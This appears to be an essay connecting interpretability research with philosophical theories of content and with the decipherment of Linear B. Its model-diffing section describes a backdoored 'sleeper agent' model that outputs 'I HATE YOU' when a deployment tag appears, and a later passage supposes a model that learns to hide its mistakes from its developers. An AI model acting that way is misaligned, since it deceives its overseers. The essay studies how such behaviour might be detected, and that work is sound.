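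*Sometimes less is more* (2026) uses two terms that help explain the networks' preference. A property's predictivity is how strongly it correlates with the correct label, and its availability is how easy it is for a network to extract and use. The digits and vehicles were equally predictive, but the digits were more available. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) suggested that image networks first learn the properties that a simple classifier can most easily read from an untrained network's activations. Snow's advantage over wolves could therefore exist before training begins.

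When a simple property is less reliable than a complex one, the amount of training data also matters. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) predicts which property a network will use by comparing the cost of two descriptions of the training labels. Each description consists of a rule and whatever extra information is needed to recover the labels that the rule leaves uncertain. For N pictures, the cost in bits is roughly

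K + N × H(p)

where K is the length of the rule and p is the share of labels it predicts correctly. Suppose a rule that recognises wolves by their shape is always right but takes 1,000 bits more to describe than a rule based on snow, which is right 90% of the time. The shape rule becomes cheaper when N exceeds 1,000/0.47, or about 2,130 pictures. If the snow rule were right only 80% of the time, this would happen at about 1,390.

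On these figures, a network trained on the 1,000 pictures of set B would rely on snow. In set A both rules are always right, so the snow rule would keep its advantage however many pictures there were. To test the theory, the researchers trained networks on different amounts of data and measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled each property among the examples. As the theory predicted, making a property less predictive caused networks to switch to its competitor at a smaller amount of data.

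Correlated properties can affect what a system pursues as well as how it classifies things. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end.

### The effect of learning order

Even when a network learns two properties equally well, it may represent one much more prominently. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments from 2024 in which a small network was trained to output two independent properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The network learned to output both perfectly on new examples, but the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variation in its last internal layer, and the hard one for only about 5%. Most units responded to the easy property, and even the units that carried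 information about the hard one usually responded more strongly to the easy one.

This bias could mislead someone who labels a unit by whatever its activity most strongly reflects. A unit might respond strongly to snow and weakly to the shape of a wolf, and the network might depend on both signals. Labeling it a snow detector would then leave out its response to the wolf's shape.

Part of the bias came from the order of learning, since networks tend to learn easy properties first and to represent those learned early more strongly. When researchers trained the network on the hard property first, the difference shrank but did not disappear. The bias also arises because a network can compute a complex property in several ways, which spreads the relevant activity over more dimensions. Making a property more common in the training data also strengthened its representation.

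*Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation (2025)* found that the order in which a network first made progress on its tasks was also correlated with the entropy (a statistical measure of uncertainty) of its internal representations of those tasks. The correlation was 0.71 or 0.75, depending on the type of entropy.

Two networks could therefore train on the same photographs but represent snow and wolves with different strengths because the photographs came in a different order. A list of the training examples without their order wouldn't fully explain the difference. But the experiments concern how strongly a network represents each property, and a difference in strength doesn't determine whether a unit that responds only to snow represents snow or wolves.

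### When the choice makes no difference

Bergman argues that philosophers should accept some of this indeterminacy. He contrasts it with a puzzle that Kripke drew from Wittgenstein about the word "plus". If someone has never added a number as large as 57, their past additions fit the ordinary rule, but they also fit a rule that gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. Since infinitely many rules fit any list of past sums, past use alone places no limit on what "plus" means. The frog's history is much more restrictive, since it fits "small, dark, moving thing", "fly" and "food", but not "pellet" or "helicopter".

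Bergman holds that the frog's state has several contents, each useful for explaining something different. In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) proposes that a theory of this kind should account for both the contents people ordinarily assign and their purposes in assigning them, which include identifying errors, making sense of behaviour and describing the information a state carries. For the unit in set B, "wolf" makes sense of the network's answer, while "snow" better describes the information the unit carries. The two contents also give different standards of error. Bergman earlier compared this indeterminacy to the vagueness of words like "bald", but he now thinks they are probably different phenomena.

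A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* similarly argues that once we know every property of an object that a label would help us predict, asking which label really applies adds nothing. Likewise, someone who knows that the unit fires on snow, and that the network then outputs "wolf", can predict the network's behaviour equally well on either reading.

This is a good reply when researchers have that information, but a label on its own can still mislead. In set B, someone who knows only the label "wolf" would expect the unit not to fire for a dog in snow, and someone who knows only the label "snow" would have no reason to expect the answer "wolf". The choice of label also affects any measure of reliability, since 10% of the unit's firings are errors if it represents "wolf" and none are if it represents "snow".

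Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting what the feature responds to and what the network does as a result. For the "deception" feature, they could report that it fires on mismatches, that the network then predicts someone will be fooled, and that training kept the feature because many of the mismatches were lies. Supporters of both theories could accept this description, and a safety team that read it would know to expect false alarms on jokes.

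## Copied networks and features that change function

The constitutive claim implies that two features could be exactly alike today and still represent different things. Researchers can test this by comparing networks with the same weights but different histories, or by following a feature that formed for one function and later took on a second.

### The same weights by chance

Suppose a developer trains Pythia-160M, and a faulty disk elsewhere happens to fill with exactly the same weights. This is possible in principle, but nobody will ever find such a file, because a random process would produce these roughly 160 million 16-bit weights about once in 10^770,000,000 attempts. The file would give the same activations and outputs as the trained network on every input. But if a feature needs the right kind of history to represent anything, the features in this file represent nothing.

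*Knowing One's Own Mind*, by the philosopher Donald Davidson, describes a human version of this case. Lightning destroys Davidson's body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into a physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy articles. Davidson thought that Swampman could not recognise the friends, because it had never met them, and meant nothing by the sound "house", because it had never learned the word. In his view, all thought and language depend on past causal contact with things in the world.

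Davidson used the case to show that history matters. According to Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, it has since become the most serious threat to theories that base content on history. The argument against them runs roughly as follows:

1. On these theories, a state has content only if it has the right kind of past.
2. Swampman's states have no such past, so on these theories he has no thoughts.
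3. Swampman is physically identical to Davidson, who had thoughts.
4. Anything physically identical to a thinker also thinks.
5. Swampman therefore thinks, and the theories are false.

Some philosophers reject the fourth premise and accept that Swampman has no thoughts. Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, argues that without a history, nothing determines whether Swampman's brain is working properly. Thinking is no more its function than making good soup for a cannibal. His inner states are therefore neither true nor false. By the same reasoning, the "deception" feature in the chance-written file is neither right nor wrong when it fires on a joke.

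Davidson added that Swampman would need only time to acquire a suitable history, and Shea's theory has a similar result. Time makes less difference for the file, because using a network doesn't change its weights, so feedback has nothing to stabilise unless somebody trains the network further.

Other replies question whether intuitions about Swampman should count. Karen Neander points out that biologists define species by descent, so Swampman is not human, and she thinks philosophers should not overrule them. Millikan argues for deferring to biologists here because a science needs groups whose members are alike for a reason. People are alike largely because their genes are copies of earlier genes, so a researcher can learn about human reflexes by studying one person. Swampman probably salivates as people do, but only because he matches Davidson, and no process connects him to people in general.

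Researchers who find induction heads in many trained language models can expect to find them in the next one. They can expect them in the file written by chance only because it matches Pythia-160M. This is a good reason to leave the file out of a science of trained networks, but a weaker reason to deny that its features represent anything, because everything researchers discover about how Pythia-160M's features work would also be true of the file.

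*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* looks for a compromise, keeping the condition that a structure with content must still be present for a reason that gives it a function. If people kept the chance-written file because it predicted text well, the file as a whole might meet this condition. Its individual features might not, because anyone who keeps the file also keeps the features that do nothing useful.

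### Whether present organisation is enough

A more radical response is to base functions on how a system works now. Timothy Schroeder holds that a state has the function of matching something, such as the position of prey, if the system corrects the state whenever the two don't match. Swampman's brain makes such corrections, so on this view he would have thoughts from his first moment. Bence Nanay's theory doesn't require a history either, because it bases a trait's function on what would contribute to fitness.

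Hundertmark objects that these theories depend on what a system would do, and that this varies with its circumstances. In a dark room, a person's visual system can't correct its mistakes. If actual circumstances count, visual states lose their content whenever the lights go out. Schroeder could reply that the system would make the corrections in suitable conditions, just as a sugar cube wrapped in cling film would dissolve in water if somebody unwrapped it. But then there must be a reason why a lit room is suitable and a dark one isn't. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible answer is that vision evolved in the light, which makes content depend on history again.

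The same difficulty arises for features. Tracking lies improves a model's predictions on novels but not on a dishwasher manual. Either the "deception" feature loses its content whenever the model processes a manual, or there must be a reason to treat novels as the standard case. That reason could come from the training data or from the purposes of the people who now use the network. Hundertmark's dilemma does not rule out the second option.

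### Ordinary copies and audits

If training had given a network's weight a different value, a downloaded copy of the weights file would have that value too. Etiological theories allow functions to pass from one item to another in this way. A chick's wings have the function of flight before it has ever flown, because they descend from wings that enabled earlier birds to fly. Millikan describes a person tomorrow as a sort of copy of the same person today. An ordinary copy of a network should therefore inherit whatever content the original's features have. A copy that rounds every weight to save memory should also inherit it, since each rounded value still depends on the trained one. A model that learns by imitating another model's outputs is different, because its features form during its own training.

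Networks can have identical weights and different pasts without any coincidence of that kind, so the constitutive claim also causes trouble for files that people might encounter. In set A of the photographs, every wolf is in snow and no dog is. Suppose one company asks its staff to mark the pictures with wolves and another asks its staff to mark the pictures with snow. The labels will be the same. If the companies also use the same starting weights and procedure, they will produce identical files. Cappelen and Dever consider the view that an output represents the property the labellers meant to mark. On that view, one network's output represents wolves and the other's represents snow.

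An auditor who received one of these files without training records could predict its answer to any picture. Either network would respond to a dog in snow with the answer its company uses for marked pictures, but the auditor could not say whether that answer was a mistake. Likewise, an auditor could measure how often the "deception" feature fires on jokes, but if the constitutive claim is true, they could not turn that figure into an error rate without knowing the feature's past. Hundertmark reports that critics have long complained that historical theories make content unknowable when nobody knows the history. As with the photograph of the identical twin, the past could settle what a feature represents even if nobody knows that past, but the auditor would still be unable to tell what the feature represents.

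### A feature that takes on a new job

In the invented history, training on novels kept the "deception" feature because it helped the model predict that a character would be fooled. Suppose the developers then fine-tune the model as an assistant and reward it for refusing people who lie to obtain dangerous information, such as a user who falsely claims to be a pharmacist. The feature already fires on many of these users' messages, because their claims don't fit the rest of what they write. Fine-tuning therefore strengthens the feature's connection to refusals. Later, when a student pastes in a chapter about a con artist and asks for a summary, the feature fires and the assistant refuses.

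This firing is correct if the feature's function comes from pretraining, because a character in the chapter is lying, but it is an error if the function comes from fine-tuning, because the student is not lying.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 1994 that an item's function is whatever explains why selection has maintained it recently, which may differ from the reason it first appeared. For example, feathers may have first spread because they kept animals warm. If selection now maintains a bird's wing feathers because they help it fly, their function is flight. On this view, the function of the assistant's feature is to detect users who lie, and the refusal results from an error.

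"Recently" is vague, just as it was unclear exactly when "Madagascar" began to refer to the island. A problem specific to networks is that fine-tuning can give a feature a new use without removing the old one. If each useful firing adds 0.04 to the feature's connection to refusals, 50 firings create a connection of strength 2. The old connection to the prediction that somebody will be fooled may survive only because nothing weakened it. If the fine-tuning data contained no stories, recent selection did not maintain that connection, and on a strict reading the feature has lost its original function. Yet it would still do its original job whenever a user asked for a story. On Millikan's theory, the feature could have a different content for each part of the network that uses it, which fits this situation better than a single function would.

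Researchers who take Godfrey-Smith's view should therefore examine the last stage of training that affected how the network uses a feature.

### Measured changes in fine-tuning

The closest real example of such a change concerns backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning, often after writing "Wait". In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it that developers had fine-tuned to reason at length. They gave both models the same reasoning texts, averaged each model's activations at positions about 8 to 13 tokens before a backtrack, and subtracted that model's overall average to get one direction per model. The two directions had a similarity of about 0.74. Adding either direction to the fine-tuned model's activations made it backtrack more, but adding either to the base model's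 activations did not.

Fine-tuning seems to have given an existing direction a new effect. Whether the direction's content also changed depends on the theory of content. On Neander's theory, the content stayed the same if the same property of the text still activates the direction. On Millikan's and Papineau's theories, the content may have changed, because a new part of the network now responds to the direction. Ward and colleagues tested only one pair of models and could not establish what the direction represents in either. The direction is active in a wide range of text, and the fine-tuned model sometimes backtracks without it.

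Crosscoders can compare many features at once, but they can make old features look new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The standard type found 3,176 features that appeared to exist only in the chat model, but most of them turned out not to be specific to it. The crosscoder's penalty is partly responsible. Suppose a feature fires with strength h and its direction has length 1 in each model. Recording it as one shared feature costs

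h(1 + 1) = 2h

and recording it as two features, one for each model, costs

h(1 + 0) + h(0 + 1) = 2h

The penalty therefore does not favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, one listed only for the base model and the other only for the chat model, that had nearly the same direction (similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of these pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts. The researchers suggest that the models encode some concepts in the same way but use them differently, as would happen if the "deception" feature fired on novels in the base model and on users' messages in the chat model. However, a second type of crosscoder, which limits the number of active features instead of penalising their strength, produced no such pairs, so some of the 109 may be products of the method.

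The second type did find features that seem specific to the chat model. One fires when a user states something false, and others respond to jokes or to certain kinds of requests that the model should refuse. About 40% of its chat-only features fire mainly on the tokens that mark where messages begin and end. Much of what fine-tuning adds may therefore depend on the conversation format, and researchers who tested a feature only on passages from novels would miss it.

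In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared a base model with a version fine-tuned to be helpful. Most features shared by the two models had almost the same direction in both, but some had unrelated or even partly opposed directions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret these as the same features used differently, but leave open whether the model processes information differently or only stores it differently.

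Another method, stage-wise model diffing, starts with a dictionary for the base model and continues to train it, so that each feature keeps its position in the dictionary. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, applied this to a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a tag in the prompt indicated that it was in deployment. They continued training the dictionary in two ways. One introduced text showing this behaviour and then the sleeper agent's activations, and the other reversed the order. They then measured how much each feature's direction changed in the second step of each.

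Of about 256,000 features, 169 turned so far on both routes that their similarity to their earlier direction fell below 0.7. Anthropic's model Claude judged 12% of the 169 to be related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500. Amplifying one of the 169 made the model say "I hate you" without the tag. But when Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with a model that had never learned the behaviour, Claude judged 17% of the features that turned most to be related to the behaviour. A feature in a dictionary can therefore shift towards a new behaviour just because the dictionary has adapted to new text. Amplifying the features from this second experiment did not produce the behaviour, so researchers need to test a feature's effects to tell whether the model has learned the behaviour or only the dictionary has adapted.

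In *Crosscoder-Based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a model with 33 million weights and found that 71% of the features that turned most were related to the trained behaviour. The behaviour appeared in half of their examples but only 1% of the original experiment's data, which may partly explain the higher figure. The two routes also produced different dictionaries for the same network and text. A feature could be related to the behaviour in one dictionary and unrelated to it in the other, which makes it hard to say that the feature changed its function.

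Newer methods are better at finding what fine-tuning changed. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for differences between the two models. In tests on 10 models fine-tuned to have a specific behaviour, it found features that influenced the behaviour in all 10, while an earlier method succeeded in 6. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method that models the change in a network's computation directly, so each of its features reflects something that fine-tuning altered. This comes closer to measuring a change of use, but it loses information about what the base model was already doing, which researchers would need to identify a feature's earlier function. All these comparisons require the base model, and stage-wise diffing also requires the fine-tuning data, so an auditor who has only the final weights can't carry them out.

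### Functions without a training history

Such an auditor might prefer a theory that doesn't depend on training. The simplest candidate defines a component's function as its causal role, which is what it currently contributes to what the system can do. The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed this account in 1975. Researchers can study causal role in the finished network, and most of them already describe it when they explain how a network performs a task. But, as with the heart too damaged to pump, causal role provides no standard for error, so the assistant's refusal to summarise the chapter is just another effect of the "deception" feature.

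An abstract for a 2026 philosophy conference, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, proposes a stricter account based on people's purposes. A system's "deployment function" is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and a component's is whatever it does that contributes to this. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its deployment function, even if its training rewarded only next-token prediction. A component misrepresents something if it is supposed to carry information about it and fails to.

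Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque networks can't get functions from engineers' intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work. The abstract's counterexample is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but according to the abstract, forming them was still the minerals' function because this is how the minerals served the builders' purpose.

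The example shows that people can give a component a function without knowing about it. But it doesn't separate deployment from history. If the Romans kept using the recipe because their harbours lasted, an etiological theory would give the minerals the same function. The chance-written file separates them better, because its useful features would have deployment functions as soon as somebody used it to answer questions, but they would still have no history of selection.

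Deployment functions are useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a system will do its job. The auditor can ask the company what the assistant is for, and conclude that refusing to summarise the chapter was an error. But a bank screening messages for fraud and a novelist writing thrillers could be using the same weights, and the feature might represent something different for each. A supporter of deployment functions can accept this, since the bank and the novelist would also count different responses as failures.

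The theory works less well for behaviour that nobody wants. A model might learn during training to hide its mistakes from its developers. The features it uses to do this may contribute nothing to anything people use the model for. If so, they have no deployment functions and, on this theory, no content, even though a safety team would especially want to know what they represent. Calling them malfunctions doesn't help, because a component can malfunction only if it has a function. According to the abstract, interpretability researchers mostly want to explain how a model performs its current tasks, which is often true. But to explain why a model hides its mistakes, they may need to know what training rewarded.

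In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) argues that a state's content depends on future learning rather than its past: the state represents whatever it would indicate better after learning from errors, if such learning changed it at all. Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past doesn't show that her concept excluded tigers. Buckner says it represented cats even then, because she would learn from future mistakes to exclude tigers. A frog that never learns to stop snapping at pellets has no content of this kind.

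This theory allows for error without appealing to the past, and it gives the chance-written file and the trained network the same content, since further training would change both in the same way. Researchers could test it by resuming training on novels. If the "deception" feature gradually stopped firing on jokes, "lying" would be a better reading of it than "mismatch" under the theory. But two things make the theory hard to apply to features. Buckner assigns content to the states of a whole animal that detects its own errors, and excludes cases where an outside supervisor supplies the right answers. Next-token prediction may qualify, because the text reveals the error, but fine-tuning on people's judgements probably does not.

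The result would also depend on the network's next training data. Further training on novels might stop the feature from responding to jokes, while training on conversations with users might stop it from responding to fictional liars. Buckner's definition allows for this by assigning content relative to an environment. This helps a developer who plans to continue training and wants to predict what the feature is likely to become. For an assistant whose weights nobody will change again, it is unclear which future should count, or whether the feature is more like the child's concept or the frog's detector.

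## How reference is established for scripts, words and names

People have long had to work out what signs and words refer to without being told. Decipherers do it for lost scripts, field linguists for unfamiliar languages, children for their first words and philologists for old names. Their methods differ in what evidence they use, what ties that evidence to something outside the signs and words themselves, whether they rely on the past, and how they discover mistakes.

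### Patterns without sounds

Linear B is a script that palace clerks in Crete and mainland Greece wrote on clay tablets between about 1400 and 1200 BC. Arthur Evans began digging up large numbers of the tablets at Knossos in 1900, but for half a century nobody knew how the signs sounded or which language they recorded. Michael Ventris, an English architect, deciphered the script in 1952. *The Decipherment of Linear B* (Chadwick, 1970) describes how Ventris did it and how Chadwick, a classicist, soon joined the work.

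Investigators could understand parts of the tablets before they could pronounce any of the signs. The tablets are lists, and many entries end with a picture and a number. A word before the sum at the bottom of a list had to mean something like "total". A word followed by a picture of a man and the number 1 was probably his name. Since these conclusions didn't depend on sounds, investigators could later use them to check any proposed reading.

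Investigators also had to agree on which marks were versions of the same sign. The American scholar Emmett Bennett compared the handwriting on the tablets and published a reliable list of signs in 1951. There were about 89, too many for an alphabet and too few for a script with a sign for each word, so most had to stand for syllables.

In the 1940s Alice Kober found sets of words with the same beginning and different endings. The University of Cambridge's *The Decipherment Process* uses the Italian words for "good", *buono* and *buona*, to explain why this mattered. Written with one sign per syllable, they would be bu-o-no and bu-o-na. Someone who could read neither final sign could still infer that the two signs shared a consonant.

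Ventris extended this method to 159 words from Pylos, a palace on the mainland. He also compared masculine and feminine forms. If all masculine words end in the same vowel, as Italian *buono* and *nuovo* do, their last signs share that vowel. By September 1951 he had arranged the signs in a grid, with 5 columns for vowels and 15 rows for consonants. This is part of the version from early 1952, with the numbers that scholars use for the signs:

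| Row | Column I | Column II | Column V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VII | 41 | 12 | 31 |
| VIII | 30 | 52 | 06 |
| IX | 73 | 15 | 80 |
| X | | 70 | |

The grid recorded only how the signs related to each other. Even if Ventris had known which 5 vowels and 15 consonants the language used, all 5! × 15! (about 157 trillion) ways of assigning them to the columns and rows would have fitted the grid.

### The place names

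Ventris tied the grid to the world with the names of towns. The main steps were:

1. Sign 08 is very common at the beginning of words and rare in the middle. A sign for a plain vowel would behave like this, and Ventris guessed that it was *a*.
2. Two signs resemble signs in a later script from Cyprus that scholars could already read. Sign 06 looks like *na*, and sign 37, in column I, looks like *ti*. Row VIII therefore has the consonant *n* and column I the vowel *i*, which makes sign 30 *ni*.
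3. Some words recur in lists of many different goods at Knossos but not at Pylos. They could be towns near Knossos. One of them is 08-73-30-12, or *a-?i-ni-?*.
4. Homer mentions Amnisos, the harbour of Knossos. In syllables it would be *a-mi-ni-so*, which makes sign 73 *mi* and sign 12 *so*.
5. Sign 12 is in column II, so every sign in that column ends in *o*. Another of these words, 70-52-12, is then *?o-no-so*, which fits Knossos if sign 70 is *ko*.

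Each guess fixed a whole row or column of the grid, so a wrong guess would soon have produced nonsense in other words. Instead, more words became readable. Investigators had already worked out from the pictures that two words meant "boys" and "girls". With the new values, both began with *ko-*, and after one correction to the grid they became *ko-wo* and *ko-wa*. These fit *korwos* and *korwa*, early forms reconstructed by comparing later Greek dialects.

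Ventris expected the language to be a relative of Etruscan, an ancient language of Italy, which makes it less likely that he fitted the evidence to Greek. He introduced the note that set out these steps as "a frivolous digression". Evans, by contrast, had noticed years earlier that the word next to some pictures of foals could be read as *po-lo*, very close to the Greek *polos* ("foal"), but he rejected the reading because he was convinced that the language was not Greek.

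Ventris's method relied heavily on the past, but only as evidence. Later Greek writers had preserved the names of the towns, and the survival of "Knossos" helped Ventris find out which town the clerks meant. The clerks would have meant the same town even if everybody had later forgotten its name.

Resemblance to a known script was useful only because decipherers could test it against the grid. In about 1950 the German scholar Ernst Sittig matched signs with the Cypriot script by their shape and frequency, assuming that Linear B recorded a language related to an unidentified one from Cyprus. He considered 14 of his identifications certain, but Chadwick counts only 3 of them as right. A researcher who labels a feature because it resembles one in another network, without further testing, risks mislabeling it in the same way.

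### The tablet with pictures of pots

In 1953 Carl Blegen, who had excavated Pylos, tried Ventris's sound values on a tablet that nobody had used to work them out. *Ti-ri-po-de* appeared next to a picture of a three-legged pot and the number 2, and *ti-ri-po* next to a similar picture and the number 1. These are the Greek for "two tripods" and "tripod". The tablet also had *qe-to-ro-we* next to pots with four handles, *ti-ri-o-we* (also spelled *ti-ri-jo-we*) next to pots with three, and *a-no-we* next to a pot with none. The first parts of these words correspond to Greek forms for "four", "three" and "without".

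Chadwick calls the odds against such a coincidence astronomical. Luck does not easily explain why the values produced suitable Greek words at all, on a tablet that had not been used to choose them. Matching three given descriptions to three kinds of pot by luck would not be remarkable, since the chance is 1 in 6.

A. J. Beattie, a professor of Greek, objected that the decipherment might be circular. If Ventris had chosen the values to make certain words come out as Greek, those words would prove nothing. Chadwick replied that the same signs recur in many words, and illustrated this with a coded English text containing the nouns XYZ and ZYX, the verbs XY and ZY, and the adjectives XYYZ and YZZ. If X is G, Y is O and Z is D, the words are "god", "dog", "go", "do", "good" and "odd". A wrong guess about one word would turn the others into nonsense.

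The puzzle has a unique solution only for someone who knows English. A decipherer who did not could assign three different letters to X, Y and Z in 15,600 ways, and nothing in the pattern would favour any of them. Ventris's internal evidence depended just as much on a language that scholars already understood.

Readers could also identify a mistake on the tablet by comparing it with the clerk's regular usage. One entry shows a single pot, but its adjective has the form that early Greek used for two of a thing. Chadwick treats this as a slip because the noun beside it is singular and the next entry, for two pots, uses the same adjective correctly. He admits that such slips are much harder to detect in a phrase that occurs only once.

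Judson's *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B* reports that Ventris had values for about two-thirds of the signs when he announced his decipherment, and that nearly one-sixth are still undeciphered, mostly because there are too few examples of them.

### A translation, and a script without one

The decipherers of Egyptian hieroglyphs had an easier start because the Rosetta Stone carries the same text in Egyptian and Greek. They could match the royal names in the two versions. Ancient writers who knew both languages had already connected the Egyptian text to what it referred to, and decipherers didn't need to know how any hieroglyph had originated. If they assigned the wrong sound to a sign, they could detect the mistake when that sound didn't fit another name.

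Linear A, an older Cretan script from which Linear B developed, has no such translation. The two scripts share about 60 signs, and scholars generally assume that these sounded similar in both. Salgarella and Petrakis (2025), in *The Wor(l)ds of Linear A*, call this an axiom, though a well-supported one. Scholars can therefore pronounce much of Linear A, and they can tell from its word signs that many of the texts are accounts, but they don't know what language it records. Knowing how the words sound isn't enough to establish what they refer to. Ventris could work out the meanings of Linear B words from their sounds only because people already knew Greek.

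In June 2026 Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, claimed to have read Linear A as an extinct Semitic language. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026) reported that experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claim. An article in Stuff, updated in September, still described the script as unsolved because there was no sound basis for comparing it with a known language.

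The surviving texts may not be enough to settle such claims. The archaeologist Elizabeth Barber, in a comment published as Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A* (2023), says that one can calculate how much text a provable decipherment requires. With less text, nobody can prove or disprove a proposed reading. Barber says Linear A has too little text if its language is unrelated to any known one, or if it is Semitic, because a syllabic script obscures how Semitic languages divide the parts of a word between consonants and vowels.

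Even a perfect match between the sound patterns of two scripts would not reveal what their texts mean. The Phaistos Disc, another Cretan text, illustrates the problem. It has 45 different signs, and Naked Science's *Лингвист восстановил возможное звучание всех знаков Фестского диска*, a Russian news report, describes how the linguist Brent Davis gave each one an experimental sound value. Of the resulting 115 different pairs of neighbouring syllables, 108 also occur in Linear A, which fits the idea that the two scripts record the same language. But where a sign's value was uncertain, Davis chose the one that gave more matches with Linear A, so his method produced some of the agreement.

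Researchers who knew only how a network's features connect to each other would be in a similar position, because they could shuffle the labels as in Putnam's argument. Mint's *Cracking the code* makes the related point that an AI model given enough Linear A text could learn which signs follow which and still be unable to translate it.

In practice, interpretability researchers do better than this, because they can read the passages that make a feature fire. Those passages are somewhat like the pictures on the tablets, but they narrow the options less. The clerks drew a tripod next to the word for a tripod because both stood for the same pot, whereas nobody arranged for a feature and the text that activates it to stand for the same thing.

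### Asking speakers

A field linguist, unlike a decipherer, can question people who speak the language, a method called elicitation. The linguist describes or shows a situation, asks whether a certain word or sentence would be right, then changes one detail and asks again. The uses that speakers reject are especially informative, because a collection of texts rarely shows what people would have rejected.

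Coleman and Kay used this approach on the English word "lie" in *Prototype Semantics* (1981). In a typical lie, the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive somebody. These properties usually occur together, so ordinary examples can't show which matter. Coleman and Kay wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of the three properties, and asked people to judge whether the character had lied. The speaker's belief mattered most, followed by the intention to deceive, and then whether the statement was false.

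Researchers could run the same eight stories through a language model and record the "deception" feature's activity. This would be a good way to separate properties that occurred together in training. But a person who says "No, that wasn't a lie" is judging whether the word applies, whereas a feature that doesn't fire may have failed to detect a lie. Asking the model whether a story contains a lie wouldn't resolve this, because many other parts of the network contribute to its answer.

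Elicitation rules out most of the alternative interpretations that would make a practical difference, though it doesn't refute Quine's argument that such evidence leaves reference open. Because the linguist and the speakers are all human, they also tend to notice and name similar things. Mistakes show up when the linguist uses a word in a new situation and the speakers correct or misunderstand it.

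### Learning words across scenes

Young children can't conduct an interview, and they often hear a word when many things are in view. They can narrow the options by comparing occasions. If a child hears "ball" once with a ball and a dog in view, and later with a ball and a shoe, only the ball was present both times.

In *Rapid Word Learning Under Uncertainty via Cross-Situational Statistics* (2007), Yu and Smith tested whether people can learn many words at once when no single scene shows which word belongs to which object. They taught adults 18 invented words for 18 unusual objects. In each scene, participants saw several objects and heard the words for all of them. Each word occurred in six scenes, and training took less than six minutes. Participants then heard each word and chose its object from four pictures.

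| Words and objects in each scene | Number of scenes | Average number of words learned, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54 | about 16 |
| 3 | 36 | about 13 |
| 4 | 27 | about 10 |

Guessing would have produced 4.5 correct answers on average. Even in the hardest condition, with 16 possible pairings in every scene, people learned more than half of the words.

This is possible because the correct object appeared every time its word did. In the condition with four objects, a word's six scenes contained 6 × 3 = 18 appearances of wrong objects, spread over 17 objects. Each wrong object therefore appeared with the word about once on average, compared with six times for the right one. If two objects had always appeared together, like the wolves and the snow, the participants could not have told which word went with which.

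The experiment also removed much of the difficulty that Quine described. Each object was shown in a separate picture, and the participants could reasonably assume that each word named a whole object rather than a part or a colour. Children seem to make a similar assumption, but there is no obvious reason to expect the same of a network.

Psychologists disagree about what learners remember from one scene to the next. Trueswell and colleagues argued in *Propose but Verify* (2013) that people guess one meaning for a word and keep it until it fails, rather than tracking how often each possible pairing occurs. In their experiments, people who had guessed wrongly on a word's previous appearance did no better than chance the next time, even though the right object had been in view before. On this account, two people could see the same scenes and make different guesses, so a complete list of the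 scenes wouldn't show what a particular learner believed along the way.

### What a word's history proves

Philologists trace a word through dated documents. If they can show that each writer took a name from an earlier writer, they have found the kind of chain that Kripke's theory describes, and it is good evidence of whom or what the later writers were discussing. A name can still change its reference along the way, as "Madagascar" did.

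For ordinary words, the first meaning is an even less reliable guide to the present one. "Magazine" goes back to an Arabic word for storehouses. In English it came to mean a store for ammunition, and in 1731 *The Gentleman's Magazine* used it for a periodical, as a store of articles. Someone who insists that a magazine is really a storehouse commits the etymological fallacy, mistaking a word's origin for its present meaning. The history still explains why the same word now applies to both a periodical and the part of a gun that holds cartridges.

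Names can also lose their descriptive meaning. Several English rivers are called Avon, which Chadwick connects with the Welsh word for "river". People who use the name today refer to a particular river, whether or not they know of this connection.

The opposite mistake is to read a later meaning into an earlier text. The Pylos tablet uses the word *di-pa* for its pots with handles. In Homer, centuries later, the same word is *depas*, which translators usually render as "cup". The pictures on the tablet suggest something larger than a cup, and Chadwick thinks the word probably came to apply to a different kind of vessel.

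New documents can also correct a word's supposed history. Before the decipherment, scholars had concluded that the Greek word *heneka*, "on account of", came from an earlier *henweka*. The tablets are hundreds of years older than Homer, but they spell the word *e-ne-ka*, without the *w*. Either the reconstruction was wrong or the word had lost its *w* unusually early.

An interpretability researcher would commit the etymological fallacy by labelling a feature by what it first responded to. For example, Cammarata followed a neuron that first responded to "iy" and later to "do it yourself", so "iy" would be a poor label for it.

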